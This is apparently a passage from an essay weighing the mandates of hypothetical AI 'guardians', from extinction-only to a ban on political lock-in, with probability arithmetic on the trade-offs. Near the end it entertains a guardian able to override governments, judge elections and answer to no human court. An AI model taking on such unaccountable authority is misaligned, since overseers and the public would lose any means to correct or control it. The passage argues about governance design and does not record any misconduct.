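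Dividing the world into territories with separate guardians suits the duty to prevent extinction least. A virus that escapes from the laxest territory can kill people in all the others. If ten guardians each have an independent 99 per cent chance of preventing such an escape over a century, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The commenter expected little war between territories because each would have a watchman to keep the peace. Extinction-only guardians would not have that duty, so they would let one territory conquer the rest by ordinary means, and the conqueror could then close the borders.

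Another commenter imagined a "Guardian Council", a team of AIs and human overseers set up by the world's powers. Its founders would be tempted to evade it and race for a decisive advantage, so it would have to watch them constantly. The commenter doubted this standoff would stay stable for long, though it might last until people built something better.

### The purist's reply

A purist, who wants to keep the extinction-only mandate, could argue that each of these changes leads to another. A guardian that stops a genocide has to decide what happens to the province afterwards. One that bans lock-in has to judge elections, then propaganda, then how parents design their children. Even the power to amend the mandate needs a test of free consent. On this view, human institutions should handle everything short of extinction, even though they sometimes do it badly.

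This reply rests on the good principle that a guardian should take over only where trial and error cannot work. Human institutions improve by making mistakes and correcting them. Failing to stop one genocide can lead to better laws and alliances before the next, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.

But trial and error cannot work under a permanent dictatorship either, because people may see what went wrong and have no means of correcting it. It makes no sense to leave lock-in to human institutions if lock-in is something they can no longer change. The purist's own principle therefore supports a ban on lock-in, along with help for survivors who cannot recover from a collapse. It gives much less support to a duty to stop atrocities, which has to be justified by the deaths that atrocities cause.

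The purist can still object that a machine with authority to remove governments is too dangerous. In the earlier invented example, an extinction-only guardian had a 5 per cent chance of failing catastrophically and left a 20 per cent risk of other existential catastrophes, which gave humanity a 76 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Suppose a ban on lock-in cut that 20 per cent risk to 8 per cent. The ban would be worth adding unless it raised the guardian's chance of failure above about 17 per cent, since 0.83 × 0.92 is roughly 0.76.

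A purist might think the chance would rise that far, because a duty to prevent lock-in would give the guardian a plausible excuse for interfering in politics. The builders could reduce this danger by allowing the guardian to reopen elections, courts and borders but never to choose who governs. The guardian would still have to decide whether an election was free, and no human court could overrule it.
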